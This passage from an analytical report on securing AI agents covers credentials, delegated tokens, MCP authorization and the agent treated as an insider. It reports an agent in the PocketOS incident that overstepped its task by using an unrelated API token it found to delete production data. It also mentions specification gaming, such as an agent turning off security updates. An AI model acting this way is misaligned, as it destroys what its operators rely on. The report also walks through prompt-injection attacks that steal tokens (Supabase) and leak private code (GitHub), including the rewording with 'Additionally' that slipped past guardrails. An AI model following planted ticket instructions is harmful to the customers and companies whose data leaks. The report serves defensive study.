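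An attacker could instead use the same ticket to request source code, since the agent can read every repository with its API token, or passwords from other people's tickets. The agent would do the searching, whereas the Drift attackers had to export support cases and search them for secrets themselves.

Only the model's choice of tool call is uncertain. The model may recognize a request as improper and decline it, but if it makes the call, existing permissions determine what happens next. People who hold this view therefore disagree mainly about whether to improve the model's choice or to restrict what its calls can do.

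### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 a team called General Analysis showed almost exactly this attack against a developer's coding agent. The developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had connected it through Supabase's MCP server to a database that Supabase hosted.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes a support system built on Supabase. Customers used a role that could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support workers could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. Supabase relies on row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each role may read or change. The agent connected with a role named service_role, which bypasses row-level security by design.

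1. The attacker filed a support ticket with a message addressed to the coding agent. It instructed the agent to read a private table called integration_tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asked the agent to show the latest open ticket.
3. The agent loaded a description of the database's tables and fetched the ticket's messages, including the attacker's.
4. It then ran two queries of its own. One read every row of the private table, and the other inserted those rows into the ticket's conversation.
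5. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and read the tokens.

Pomerium points out that the agent violated no database permission. A support worker answering the same ticket by hand couldn't have leaked the tokens, because her role had no access to the table. The attacker also gained credentials that might open other systems, so a case that begins with a misdirected agent can continue as an ordinary case of stolen credentials.

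General Analysis demonstrated the attack on a vulnerable application it had built itself. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, and that most programs of this kind, including Cursor, require the user to approve each tool call. The developer would have had to approve the two queries or turn approval off. But Supabase warns that users get tired of approving calls, and that an attacker can hide the revealing part of a call off screen.

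On the forum Hacker News, a Supabase engineer described changes the company had made a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged a read-only mode, its server wrapped every query result in text discouraging the model from following instructions in the data, and automated tests checked that even weaker models didn't fall for the attack. The engineer said the published attacks no longer worked after these changes, but that prompt injection in general remained unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages.

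By September Supabase was less hopeful. It wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and that developers should never connect an agent directly to production data. It recommended using test databases or anonymized copies instead. That is good advice for someone building an application, but it doesn't help the owner of a support agent, which needs real customer data to answer a question about an invoice.

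### Private code in a public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered technical preview in February 2026, lets developers describe an automated task in plain English. An agent then carries it out inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running jobs when something happens in a repository. An agent might sort incoming issues, the public bug reports and requests that people file on a project's page.

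*GitLost* (2026) describes how Sasi Levi and colleagues at Noma, which sells security products for AI agents, got an AI agent to publish private files. Their workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a public comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in the public repository that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. One item asked what was in a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files from both repositories and posted them in a public comment.

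Unlike the Supabase attack, this one did not need a developer to be present, because a new issue triggered it automatically. The attacker needed no access to the organization, since strangers can normally open issues in a public repository. The agent could read the private repository, which strangers could not, and it had permission to comment publicly.

Noma's researchers ran the demonstration in a repository under the company's own account, where they chose the settings, and the leaked file was a harmless README. An organization that gave its agent no access to other repositories would not have been exposed in this way. But Microsoft began its own research after observing real prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment in an issue. A maintainer viewing the issue in a browser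 would not have seen the comment, but the model receives it in the raw text.

The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish and did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it.

GitHub released Agentic Workflows for general use on 28 October. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), agents now get read-only permissions by default and run in an isolated container behind a firewall. A separate job scans their proposed changes before another applies them, and owners can require a person's approval before anything is written. Agents can also run in small virtual machines with enclaves designed to prevent leaks between repositories.

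Read-only access would not have stopped Noma's attack, because the agent only had to read the private file and submit a comment for posting. The scan or a human reviewer might have caught the comment. The enclaves address this attack most directly, but Rojas describes only what they are designed to do and reports no test of them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that GitHub's protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that the owner gives direct write permission. An agent's safety therefore still depends on how its owner configures it.

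### Rules for what one agent may combine

The Supabase and GitHub agents both had what the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data to the attacker. An agent that lacks any one of these can't be used to steal data in this way. This rule is attractive because a company can check a design against it without predicting how the model will behave.

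Supabase credits Willison but restates his list "in technical terms" as a model that interprets instructions, autonomous tool calls, and access to private data. This version omits untrusted text and a way to send data out, so it would describe nearly every useful agent in a company, including many that no outsider can influence.

Willison notes that the Supabase server's read-only setting removes one of the three abilities, because the agent can no longer write the stolen tokens into a ticket. He still saw an enormous risk in connecting even a read-only server to a database, and Supabase considers injection the main concern in that mode. One reason is that the agent may have other tools, and Willison observes that most of these attacks rely on users who combine several MCP servers. If the agent can also open web pages, it can send the stolen data to an attacker by including it in the address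 of a page it requests from the attacker's server. An owner therefore has to count the abilities of the whole agent, not of each connection.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a similar rule in October 2025 under the name Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
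- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If the task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's, which concerns only data theft. If a ticket misled the support agent into overwriting the nightly backups, no data would leave the company, so only Meta's rule would cover it.

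The support agent has all three properties. The company can't remove the untrusted input, because the agent's job is to answer strangers' tickets. It could disconnect the agent from the database and the code, but then the agent could only answer general questions from the manual. Or it could let the agent look things up and draft replies, and have an employee send them. The employee would then have to notice that the invoices in a draft belong to a different customer, after reading perhaps two hundred harmless drafts that day. Supabase describes the same weakness in approval prompts.

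Applying the rule also requires knowing which text is untrusted, which can be difficult. In the Supabase case, the attacker's instructions came from the company's own database. An agent that reads only internal sources may still read text that a customer typed into a form months ago. The rule is also more useful for identifying the most dangerous designs than for showing that others are safe, because an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent with no private data that reads strangers' text and can edit the public documentation could still be led to add a link to malware.

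### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

Supabase's post also recommends CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") for people who run the whole system themselves, including the model. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed this design in 2025. It lets an agent read untrusted text and use private data in the same task, but prevents the text from determining which actions the agent takes.

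CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the trusted user's request but never the untrusted text, and writes a short program that carries out the request. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return information. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies.

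With CaMeL, the support agent would handle the attacker's ticket like this:

1. The head of support's instruction is to answer each new ticket using the customer's record. From that instruction alone, the privileged model writes a program that fetches the ticket, extracts the question, looks up the customer whose login filed the ticket, drafts an answer and posts it.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and labels its text as untrusted.
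3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the question. The attacker's paragraph may influence what it returns, but this model cannot query the database.
4. The interpreter looks up the record that belongs to the login, so the attacker gets his own.
5. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the question and the record. The interpreter checks that the person who filed the ticket may see everything the draft draws on, and posts it.

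The attacker can still get a foolish answer posted to his own ticket, but he can't add a lookup that the program doesn't contain. If the privileged model had mistakenly written a program that took the customer's name from the ticket's text, the name would be labeled as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy could block the lookup. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the permission is tied to the particular piece of data and the interpreter doesn't have to rely on the service account's full permissions.

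A Hacker News commenter suggested a simpler arrangement of this kind for the Supabase case. One model context would read the tickets, another would query the database, and ordinary code between them would enforce fixed rules. The commenter thought it was insane to connect Cursor to a production database because Cursor has only one context.

An agent completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. The privileged model must write its program before any model has read the ticket, but some tickets have to be read before anyone can know what to do. An agent investigating a bug, for example, decides where to look next from what it has just read. The program can include branches for the kinds of ticket the privileged model foresees, but an unusual bug won't fit any of them. A request such as "do what this customer's email asks" fits the design worst, because what it asks for is entirely in the untrusted text.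 Policies will also block some harmless calls, causing the agent to fail at legitimate tasks unless a person allows those calls.

This loss would be small for an agent that answers routine billing questions, since its steps are nearly the same each time, but a debugging agent would lose much of what makes it useful. CaMeL in effect makes an agent's calls predictable again, like the billing program's, but companies adopted agents partly to automate work for which nobody could write such a program.

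### Whether models can learn to resist

These restrictions would matter less if models reliably ignored instructions from unauthorized people. A Supabase engineer reported that even a less capable model, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, was much less likely to fall for an attack after the company wrapped its query results in warnings. A defender could reasonably expect stronger models to do better still.

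But stopping published attacks is limited evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker would reword a failed attack until it succeeded. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind and revises after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) states in its subtitle that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

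The GitHub case from July 2026 is a small example. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this kind of leak, and Levi's team tried variations of their request against them. Adding the word "Additionally" was enough to get the private file published. Levi says the word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing, but that explanation is a guess. The test preceded GitHub's October release, so it doesn't show whether the same wording would work against the current protections. It also doesn't give a success rate, which would require many attempts under fixed conditions.

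An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If a model follows a hostile ticket one time in a hundred and attempts are independent, an attacker who files n tickets succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 tickets and 95% for 300. At one time in a thousand, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tickets. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a sentence that the model always rejects doesn't help, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer tickets than the formula predicts. By contrast, a database that denies a role access to a table will deny it no matter how many times the attacker tries.

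Resistance is still useful. An attacker who has to file 3,000 hostile tickets instead of one has a much harder job and is more likely to attract attention. Companies manage a similar risk with employees, who sometimes fall for deceptive emails, by training them and limiting what each one can do. But the arithmetic suggests that a company should treat a model's resistance as lowering the odds of a successful attack, and should not give an agent access that would be disastrous if resistance failed once.

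Some people think the problem goes deeper than training. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that data and instructions have no natural separation, and that the same is true for humans. Another replied that a person told to type up a page will type it even if the page says to throw it away. The first commenter countered with a page that reports a laboratory accident that has badly hurt people and asks the reader to call for help, in which case a sensible typist would stop typing and call.

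The support agent faces a more ordinary version of this problem. A ticket that says "please cancel my subscription" is an instruction from an untrusted person, but the agent should probably carry it out, since an agent that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be useless. The model therefore has to judge whether this person has the authority to make this request. Hardy's operating system got the same question wrong because it checked only the compiler's permission. A capable enough model might judge it well, but it would have to do so from text that the attacker partly wrote.

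Other commenters disagreed about whether engineers could impose the separation from outside. One pointed to the telephone network, where people used to get free long-distance calls by whistling the right tones into the receiver, until engineers moved the control signals off the voice line. Someone replied that such isolation works when the thing handling the data is too simple to be persuaded, and becomes harder as it gets smarter. CaMeL fits both arguments, since an interpreter that cannot understand the ticket makes the final decision, and the agent can't do some tasks as a result.

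The commenter who doubted the telephone comparison proposed a rule for agents without such an interpreter. Whenever an agent processes text from someone, its permissions should shrink to those that both the agent and that person have. Under this rule, the agent in the Supabase case would have dropped to a customer's permissions as soon as it read the ticket, and its query for the private tokens would have failed. The developer's next legitimate query would also have failed unless she started a new session. The rule also requires a reliable record of who wrote each piece of text. A delegated token wouldn't provide this, because in the Supabase case it would have named the developer, who was entitled to read the table, rather than the stranger who wrote the ticket.

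## The view that an agent needs its own identity and delegated authority

A delegated token would have named both the developer and the agent working for her, though it would not have stopped the Supabase attack. Most credentials that agents use today name only one party. Many people who write identity standards think this omission matters most, because companies know how to handle users, who answer for what they do, and fixed programs, which do what their code specifies. An agent differs from both because it acts on its own interpretation of someone else's request.

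When an agent impersonates a user, the service's log shows only the user. South, in the OpenID Foundation's paper, calls this "a black hole for accountability and forensics". An investigator who finds that a user's account exported the customer list can't tell whether she did it herself, whether she asked her agent to, or whether the agent misunderstood her. Fisher and Galluzzo, in their post for NIST, conclude that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

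This view has commercial backers too. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported South's work on the paper, and South reports that Microsoft and Okta are rolling out identity products for agents. NIST has no such products to sell and reached much the same conclusion, though its post draws on public comments, including some from vendors such as SpruceID.

It is less obvious what an agent's identity should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, a configuration of it with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that somebody has delegated to it. The running process is the easiest to identify. SPIFFE, a framework that several of these authors recommend, works much like workload identity federation. A service inside the company's infrastructure checks the process and issues it a short-lived identity document. The document proves only that the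 company launched this process, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

Separate identities also mean more identities to manage. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Companies already forget about old service accounts, and thousands of new agent accounts could make this worse. South proposes managing agents the way companies manage staff. Many companies use a standard called SCIM to open, change and close employees' accounts. An experimental extension would give each agent an entry with an owner, and deleting the entry would remove the agent's access everywhere. That would give companies a way to end an agent's access that service accounts lack, provided that somebody remembers to delete the entry.

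### One query with three credentials

Suppose Maria, a support worker, asks the support agent to answer a ticket from a customer, Ortega, who thinks an invoice is wrong. The agent has to read his record, and it could use the shared service account, Maria's access token, or a delegated token that lets it read customer records for five minutes.

| | Shared service account | Maria's own token | Delegated token |
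|---|---|---|---|
| What the database can check | Whether the account may read customer records | Whether Maria may read them | Whether Maria may, whether this agent may act for her, and whether the token covers this operation here |
| What the log shows | The service account read Ortega's record | Maria read it | The support agent read it for Maria |
| What a thief of the credential gains | Every customer record, until somebody changes the secret | Everything the token permits, at every service that accepts it, until it expires | Customer records in this database, for up to five minutes |
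| What somebody who misdirects the agent gains | Every customer record | Everything the token permits, under Maria's name | Every customer record that Maria may read, under the agent's name |

The delegated token does best in the first three rows. If the login system bound the token to a key, it would be even less useful to a thief. But in the last row it is only slightly better than the service account, because Maria's job requires her to read every customer's record.

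Using Maria's token is the simplest form of impersonation, and the database treats the agent as Maria. In a safer form, a login system can issue a token in her name that works only briefly, for a few operations or only once. A thief would gain less from such a token, but the log would still show only Maria.

### Token exchange step by step

The standard way to get a delegated token is older than today's agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) defined it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They had in mind a service that has to call another service to fulfil a user's request. The support agent's host program is in a similar position.

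1. Maria logs in to the support software, and the host program receives an access token for her session. The platform that runs the agent gives it a short-lived identity token of its own.
2. The host sends both tokens to the authorization server. Maria's is the subject token, for the person whose authority the agent wants to use. The agent's is the actor token, for the party that will use it. The host also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
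3. The authorization server checks that both tokens are valid and that company policy lets this agent act for Maria. Her token may already name the agent as an eligible actor, in a field called "may_act".
4. If everything is in order, the server returns a new token and normally its lifetime. It can grant less than the host requested, in which case it must state what it granted. It can also refuse to issue a token for that service at all.
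5. The host attaches the new token to the query. The database checks it, returns the record and logs both names.

Jones and colleagues recommend that the server also identify the program that sends the request. Otherwise anyone who stole Maria's token could exchange it for tokens to other services. They also warn against requesting one token for several services, because every requested scope then applies to all of them. A token with "read" and "write" for the ticket service and the database would allow changes to customer records even if the agent needed to write only to tickets.

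The new token is a JSON Web Token, a common format in which the server signs a short list of named statements. Its contents might look like this.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://customers.example.com",
  "scope": "customer.read",
  "exp": 1794823500
}
```

| Field | Meaning | How the database uses it |
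|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The authorization server that created the token | It checks the signature with that server's key |
| sub (subject) | Maria, whose authority the agent is using | It looks up what Maria may read |
| act (actor) | The agent that is acting for her | It looks up what the agent may do, and writes both names in the log |
| aud (audience) | The one service that should accept the token | It rejects a token meant for any other service |
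| scope | The operations the token permits | It refuses anything except reading customer records |
| exp (expiry) | A time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 16 November 2026 | It rejects the token after that time |

A token can also carry a "client_id", which identifies the software that requested it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, would keep the client separate from the actor in tokens. A company might register one agent platform as a client and run forty agents on it, and an investigator would want to know which one read Ortega's record.

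The standard allows all this but doesn't require it. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to name the agent in the new token. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that show only Maria. The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid and doesn't link the new one to them. If an administrator cancels Maria's session, the delegated token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it too. Short lifetimes reduce much of this risk, and the token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

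### The intersection rule

A delegated token lets a service apply a stricter rule than it could with the user's or the agent's identity alone. A request should succeed only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it, so the allowed operations are U ∩ A ∩ T, where U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do and T is what the task needs. For Ortega's ticket, the rule might work out as follows.

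| Operation | Maria may | The agent may | The task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ortega's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another customer's invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund Ortega | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the invoicing program's source code | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

With a service account, only the agent's column applies, so the agent could show Maria source code that she isn't entitled to see. With Maria's own token, only her column applies, so the agent could issue refunds that the company never meant it to issue. Checking both columns prevents these two problems, but only the task column stops the agent from reading another customer's invoices, which is what the attacker in the ticket attack wanted.

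The sample token enforces the task column only roughly, because its scope allows reading customer records but can't limit access to Ortega's. According to NIST, dissatisfaction with such coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program describe the access it wants in detail, such as one customer's invoices. The extension provides a format for detailed requests but doesn't solve the older problem of deciding in advance what a task needs.

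The user column also gets complicated when an agent serves several people. Suppose Maria asks the agent about Ortega's invoice in a chat channel that includes an outside contractor. If the agent answers with Maria's permissions, the contractor sees the reply even if they lack those permissions. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. Strictly applied, this means limiting the agent to permissions that everyone in the channel has, so each new member could make it less useful. South found no widely used protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

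### What the Model Context Protocol requires

So far the agent has called the database directly, but when it goes through a tool server there are two connections to protect. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, has firm rules for both:

- The agent's software must name the tool server when it asks for a token, so that the authorization server can limit the token to that server.
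- The tool server must check that each token was meant for it, and reject any other.
- The tool server must never pass the agent's token on to the service behind it. For that connection it needs a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

Suppose the company connects its agent to a ticket tool and to another vendor's calendar tool, and both accept tokens from the company's login system. Without the first two rules, a dishonest calendar vendor could present the agent's token to the ticket tool, which would treat the vendor as the agent. The ban on forwarding protects the connection between a tool server and the services it calls, such as a code host. To accept tokens meant for a tool server, the code host would have to drop its own audience check, and it might then accept a token stolen from any tool server.

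The revision also covers a confused deputy problem in the sign-in process. A tool server may use a single registration with the code host for every agent that connects. A user who has approved that registration once may not see the code host's consent screen again, so an attacker could connect their own software to the tool server and use the earlier approval. The tool server must obtain the user's consent separately for each client that registers with it.

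These rules have gaps. The first has no effect unless the authorization server supports audience limits, and short token lifetimes are only recommended. The Model Context Protocol also makes authorization optional. Its specification says that tool servers running on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment, where developers often keep long-lived API keys. The rules don't require the tool server's separate token to name Maria or her agent, so the code host's log may show only the tool server.

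The protocol has changed in response to some of the standards writers' complaints. In 2025 South objected to Dynamic Client Registration, which let any program register itself with a server and so created many clients that nobody could trace to a responsible party. The July revision deprecated it in favour of documents that a client's owner publishes at a web address, so a server can at least connect the client to whoever controls that address (WorkOS, 2026). This helps less with programs on a user's own computer, because any program there can claim a local address. In June the protocol also gained an option that lets a company's login system grant employees access to every approved tool server when they sign in, according to a developer's blog post, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (DEV Community, 2026).

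It is hard to tell how many tool servers follow the rules. The protocol has spread quickly, but the count of public agent tools in the first section doesn't show how they check tokens. WorkOS wrote in September 2026 that developers still widely omit both the naming of the server and the audience check, although naming the server has been compulsory since June 2025. It gave no figure, and the remark may refer partly to published guides. Companies that use outside tool servers would do better to test them than to assume compliance. The test takes a few minutes and consists of sending a server a token meant for a different one, which it should refuse.

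### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Delegation gets harder when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the support agent can read Ortega's record and reply to his ticket, and it asks a billing agent to check the arithmetic on his invoice. The billing agent only needs to read the invoice, so its token should allow only that, work only at the database, and expire no later than the support agent's own authority. If a note on the invoice misleads the billing agent, the agent still can't post to the ticket or look up other customers. Otsuka and colleagues state the general principle that each step may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them.

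South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. In the centralized approach, the support agent asks the authorization server to exchange its token for a narrower one. The company can apply its policy and cancel access in one place, but every handover takes an extra request. The decentralized approach uses tokens such as macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. In a macaroon, each added restriction changes the token's signature in a way the next holder can't undo, so the billing agent could add a limit to its token but not remove one.

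Cancelling access is the weak point of the decentralized method. If Maria withdraws the support agent's authority, the narrower tokens may already have passed through several agents, and she has no reliable way to cancel them all. South considers this problem largely unsolved. The Shared Signals Framework protocol can notify the services that support it of a cancellation, and South also suggests limiting how many times a token can be used. If a billing agent's token works only three times, the agent can do only a limited amount before anyone notices a problem, however fast it runs.

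### The missing standard for delegation chains

If the billing agent calls the database, the token should ideally show the whole path from Maria through the support agent to the billing agent. Jones and colleagues provide an "act" field for this, which identifies the billing agent as the current actor and can contain a further "act" field for the support agent. But services must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and may use the inner entries only as information.

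Suppose the company's security team learns that an attacker controls the support agent. The billing agent and Maria's account are not compromised. A database that follows the standard is not allowed to use the support agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the request. The authorization server could stop issuing such tokens, but it would need its own rule to do so. The standard also does not require each token in a chain to permit less than the previous one.

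The database must also trust the authorization server's record of the path. This is reasonable when one company runs both. But if the support agent hands work to a supplier's agent, the two companies have different authorization servers, and the final service has to rely on a record of steps that happened partly in another company's systems. South wants the final service to be able to cryptographically verify the entire path back to the user. SPIFFE helps less here because it depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure that runs the agent.

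Several authors have proposed ways to fill the gap, mostly in Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expire after about six months unless renewed. A draft's existence is weak evidence that the IETF will adopt it.

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain. Their draft of 15 June offers six sets of rules. Some reveal the whole chain and others only part of it or only the current actor, since a company may not want a supplier to see all its internal agents. The draft expires on 17 December.
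- McGuinness deals with a more basic inconsistency. Different kinds of token record the actor differently, so companies fall back on private conventions. His draft proposes one structure, with a label for the type of actor, and was due to expire on 1 November unless he renewed it.
- Transaction Tokens, which NIST describes, would carry the details of an authorization along a series of calls, so that authority shrinks as people and agents pass it on.
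- The AIMS draft combines existing standards into an overall design for agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April 2026 that its security sections were still unwritten.

Otsuka and colleagues concluded that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several steps. Drafts since then describe the same gap, so a company that needs to verify such chains today has to build its own solution or buy a vendor's. South worries that vendors' separate systems will each have different weaknesses and force developers to repeat the same integration work.

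### NIST's project

NIST's work on the subject began with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which was open to comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. They asked about least privilege, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how it could convey what it intends, and how to bind a person's approval to the agent that acts on it. They also asked about data that becomes more sensitive when combined. An agent may draw on several sources that are harmless alone and produce an answer more sensitive than any of them, which raises the problem of who may see that answer.

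The project would cover only agents that companies run themselves, where they control both the agent and the systems it uses, and would leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's conference talk announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from a group that studies threats to agent identity, answered a separate NIST request about agent security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wanted any discussion of agent security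 to start with identity. Its members have an obvious interest in that priority.

By November 2026 NIST had still not produced the guide. Galluzzo's announcement of a 10 November talk describes the project as planned. NCCoE has posted a summary of the comments on its project page and replaced the fixed comment period with continuous review. Companies therefore have a list of relevant standards but no official example of how to combine them. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that companies needn't wait, because short-lived tokens limited to one service and a narrow scope are already available.

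### A hijacked agent with a perfect identity

Better credentials don't stop untrusted text from misleading an agent, and critics say better identities don't either. The guidance covered by Enterprise Security Tech recommends a distinct identity for every agent, but it also describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while their actions look legitimate in the audit log.

Suppose the attacker's ticket asks for Ortega's invoices, and the agent handling it for Maria presents the sample token. Every field in the token is valid, so the database returns the invoices and logs that the support agent read them for Maria. That log would help investigators trace the access to the agent instead of wrongly blaming Maria, but only after the invoices had leaked.

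Defenders can reply that the token had the wrong person as its subject. Maria started the task, but the customer who filed the ticket is the one who wants the information. He logged in to file it, so the company's login system can identify him. If the host program exchanged his login for a token with him as the subject, the database would check his rights and deny access to Ortega's record.

This is a strong reply for customer support, and close to Hardy's preferred remedy, since the agent would use the customer's authority for the customer's business. But the agent would still need rights that no customer has, such as permission to read internal troubleshooting notes, so it would face Hardy's difficulty with programs that hold two authorities. Ordinary code in the host should choose the token for each call, because a model could be manipulated into choosing the wrong one.

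The reply works less well for an agent that serves as an employee's personal assistant. Suppose Maria asks the agent to go through her inbox, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward a contract. Maria did ask for the work, and the sender may have no account that a token could name. The agent is allowed to use her authority to read the contract and send mail, so every token check passes. Only a narrow definition of the task could prevent the misuse, and "go through my inbox" is too broad.

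South suggests involving Maria again when a request looks risky. A protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets the agent ask for approval outside its own conversation. The authorization server sends a notification to Maria's phone with a short description of the request, and the agent can continue with other work until she responds. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can't approve the request on her phone, but he may be able to influence the description she sees if the agent writes it.

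Frequent approval requests would soon cause the fatigue that Supabase warns of. In South's example, an agent told to shift an advertising budget towards the adverts that get the most clicks could make hundreds of calls in seconds. NIST compares the danger to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until she approves one to make them stop. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that such approvals can keep up with autonomous agents at all. Approvals probably work best for a few rare and expensive actions, such as payments above a fixed amount.

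Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop can avoid most of these controls. They click and type in a session where the user is already logged in, so they never request a token, and their activity looks to the service like the user's own. South says the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. An IETF proposal called Web Bot Auth would have agents sign their web requests, but the signature would only identify the platform running the agent, not limit what the agent may do in the user's account.

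Even with every token and log entry in place, a company's records show only who acted, for whom and with what permission. If the support agent read Ortega's invoices for a reason of its own, with no attacker involved, the database would log the same entry as when Maria asked the agent to check them.

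## The view that the agent itself must be treated as an insider

An agent can do harm even when nobody has stolen a token or written a misleading ticket. Suppose a customer reports that PDF exports fail, and the support agent discovers that the company's cloud storage is full. In the code, it finds the forgotten storage token from the first section, which permits overwriting the nightly backups. It replaces the oldest backups with empty files, which the storage service allows because the token is valid. The exports work again, and the agent closes the ticket.

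Security teams use "insider threat" for both an employee who sells the customer list and one who deletes the wrong folder by mistake. People who hold the fourth view want threat models to list the agent as an insider, as well as the outsiders who might steal from it or mislead it.

Governments have come close to this position. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies use the phrase "insider threat" narrowly, for an agent that an attacker has taken over to exploit its legitimate access. But they also describe agents that cause harm while pursuing the goals their owners set, such as one that is told to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this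 specification gaming, or meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agencies' example is invented, but a small company called PocketOS had suffered a real loss of this kind a week earlier. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss on X about a day later, and *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the fullest copy of his account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

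1. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran in Cursor, the code editor from the Supabase demonstration, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data.
3. The deletion required an API token. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
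4. The token also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes. Crane says PocketOS did not know this.
5. The agent sent one request. Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, the live records of PocketOS's customers. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.
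7. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.
8. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, according to a later post by Crane that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces.

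Crane wrote his main post before the recovery, so some accounts that rely on it describe a permanent loss. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

Both companies published the same request, and they agree that the token was stored on PocketOS's side. Only Crane can vouch for the original task, the credential mismatch and the purpose of the token. He had reason to stress the vendors' failings, because his customers were angry and he had contacted lawyers. But he also published details that embarrass PocketOS, such as the stored token, which makes his account more believable.

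The evidence for why the agent deleted the volume is much weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the text in front of it and has no reliable record of what produced the action. A question that implies blame may also make an apology more likely.

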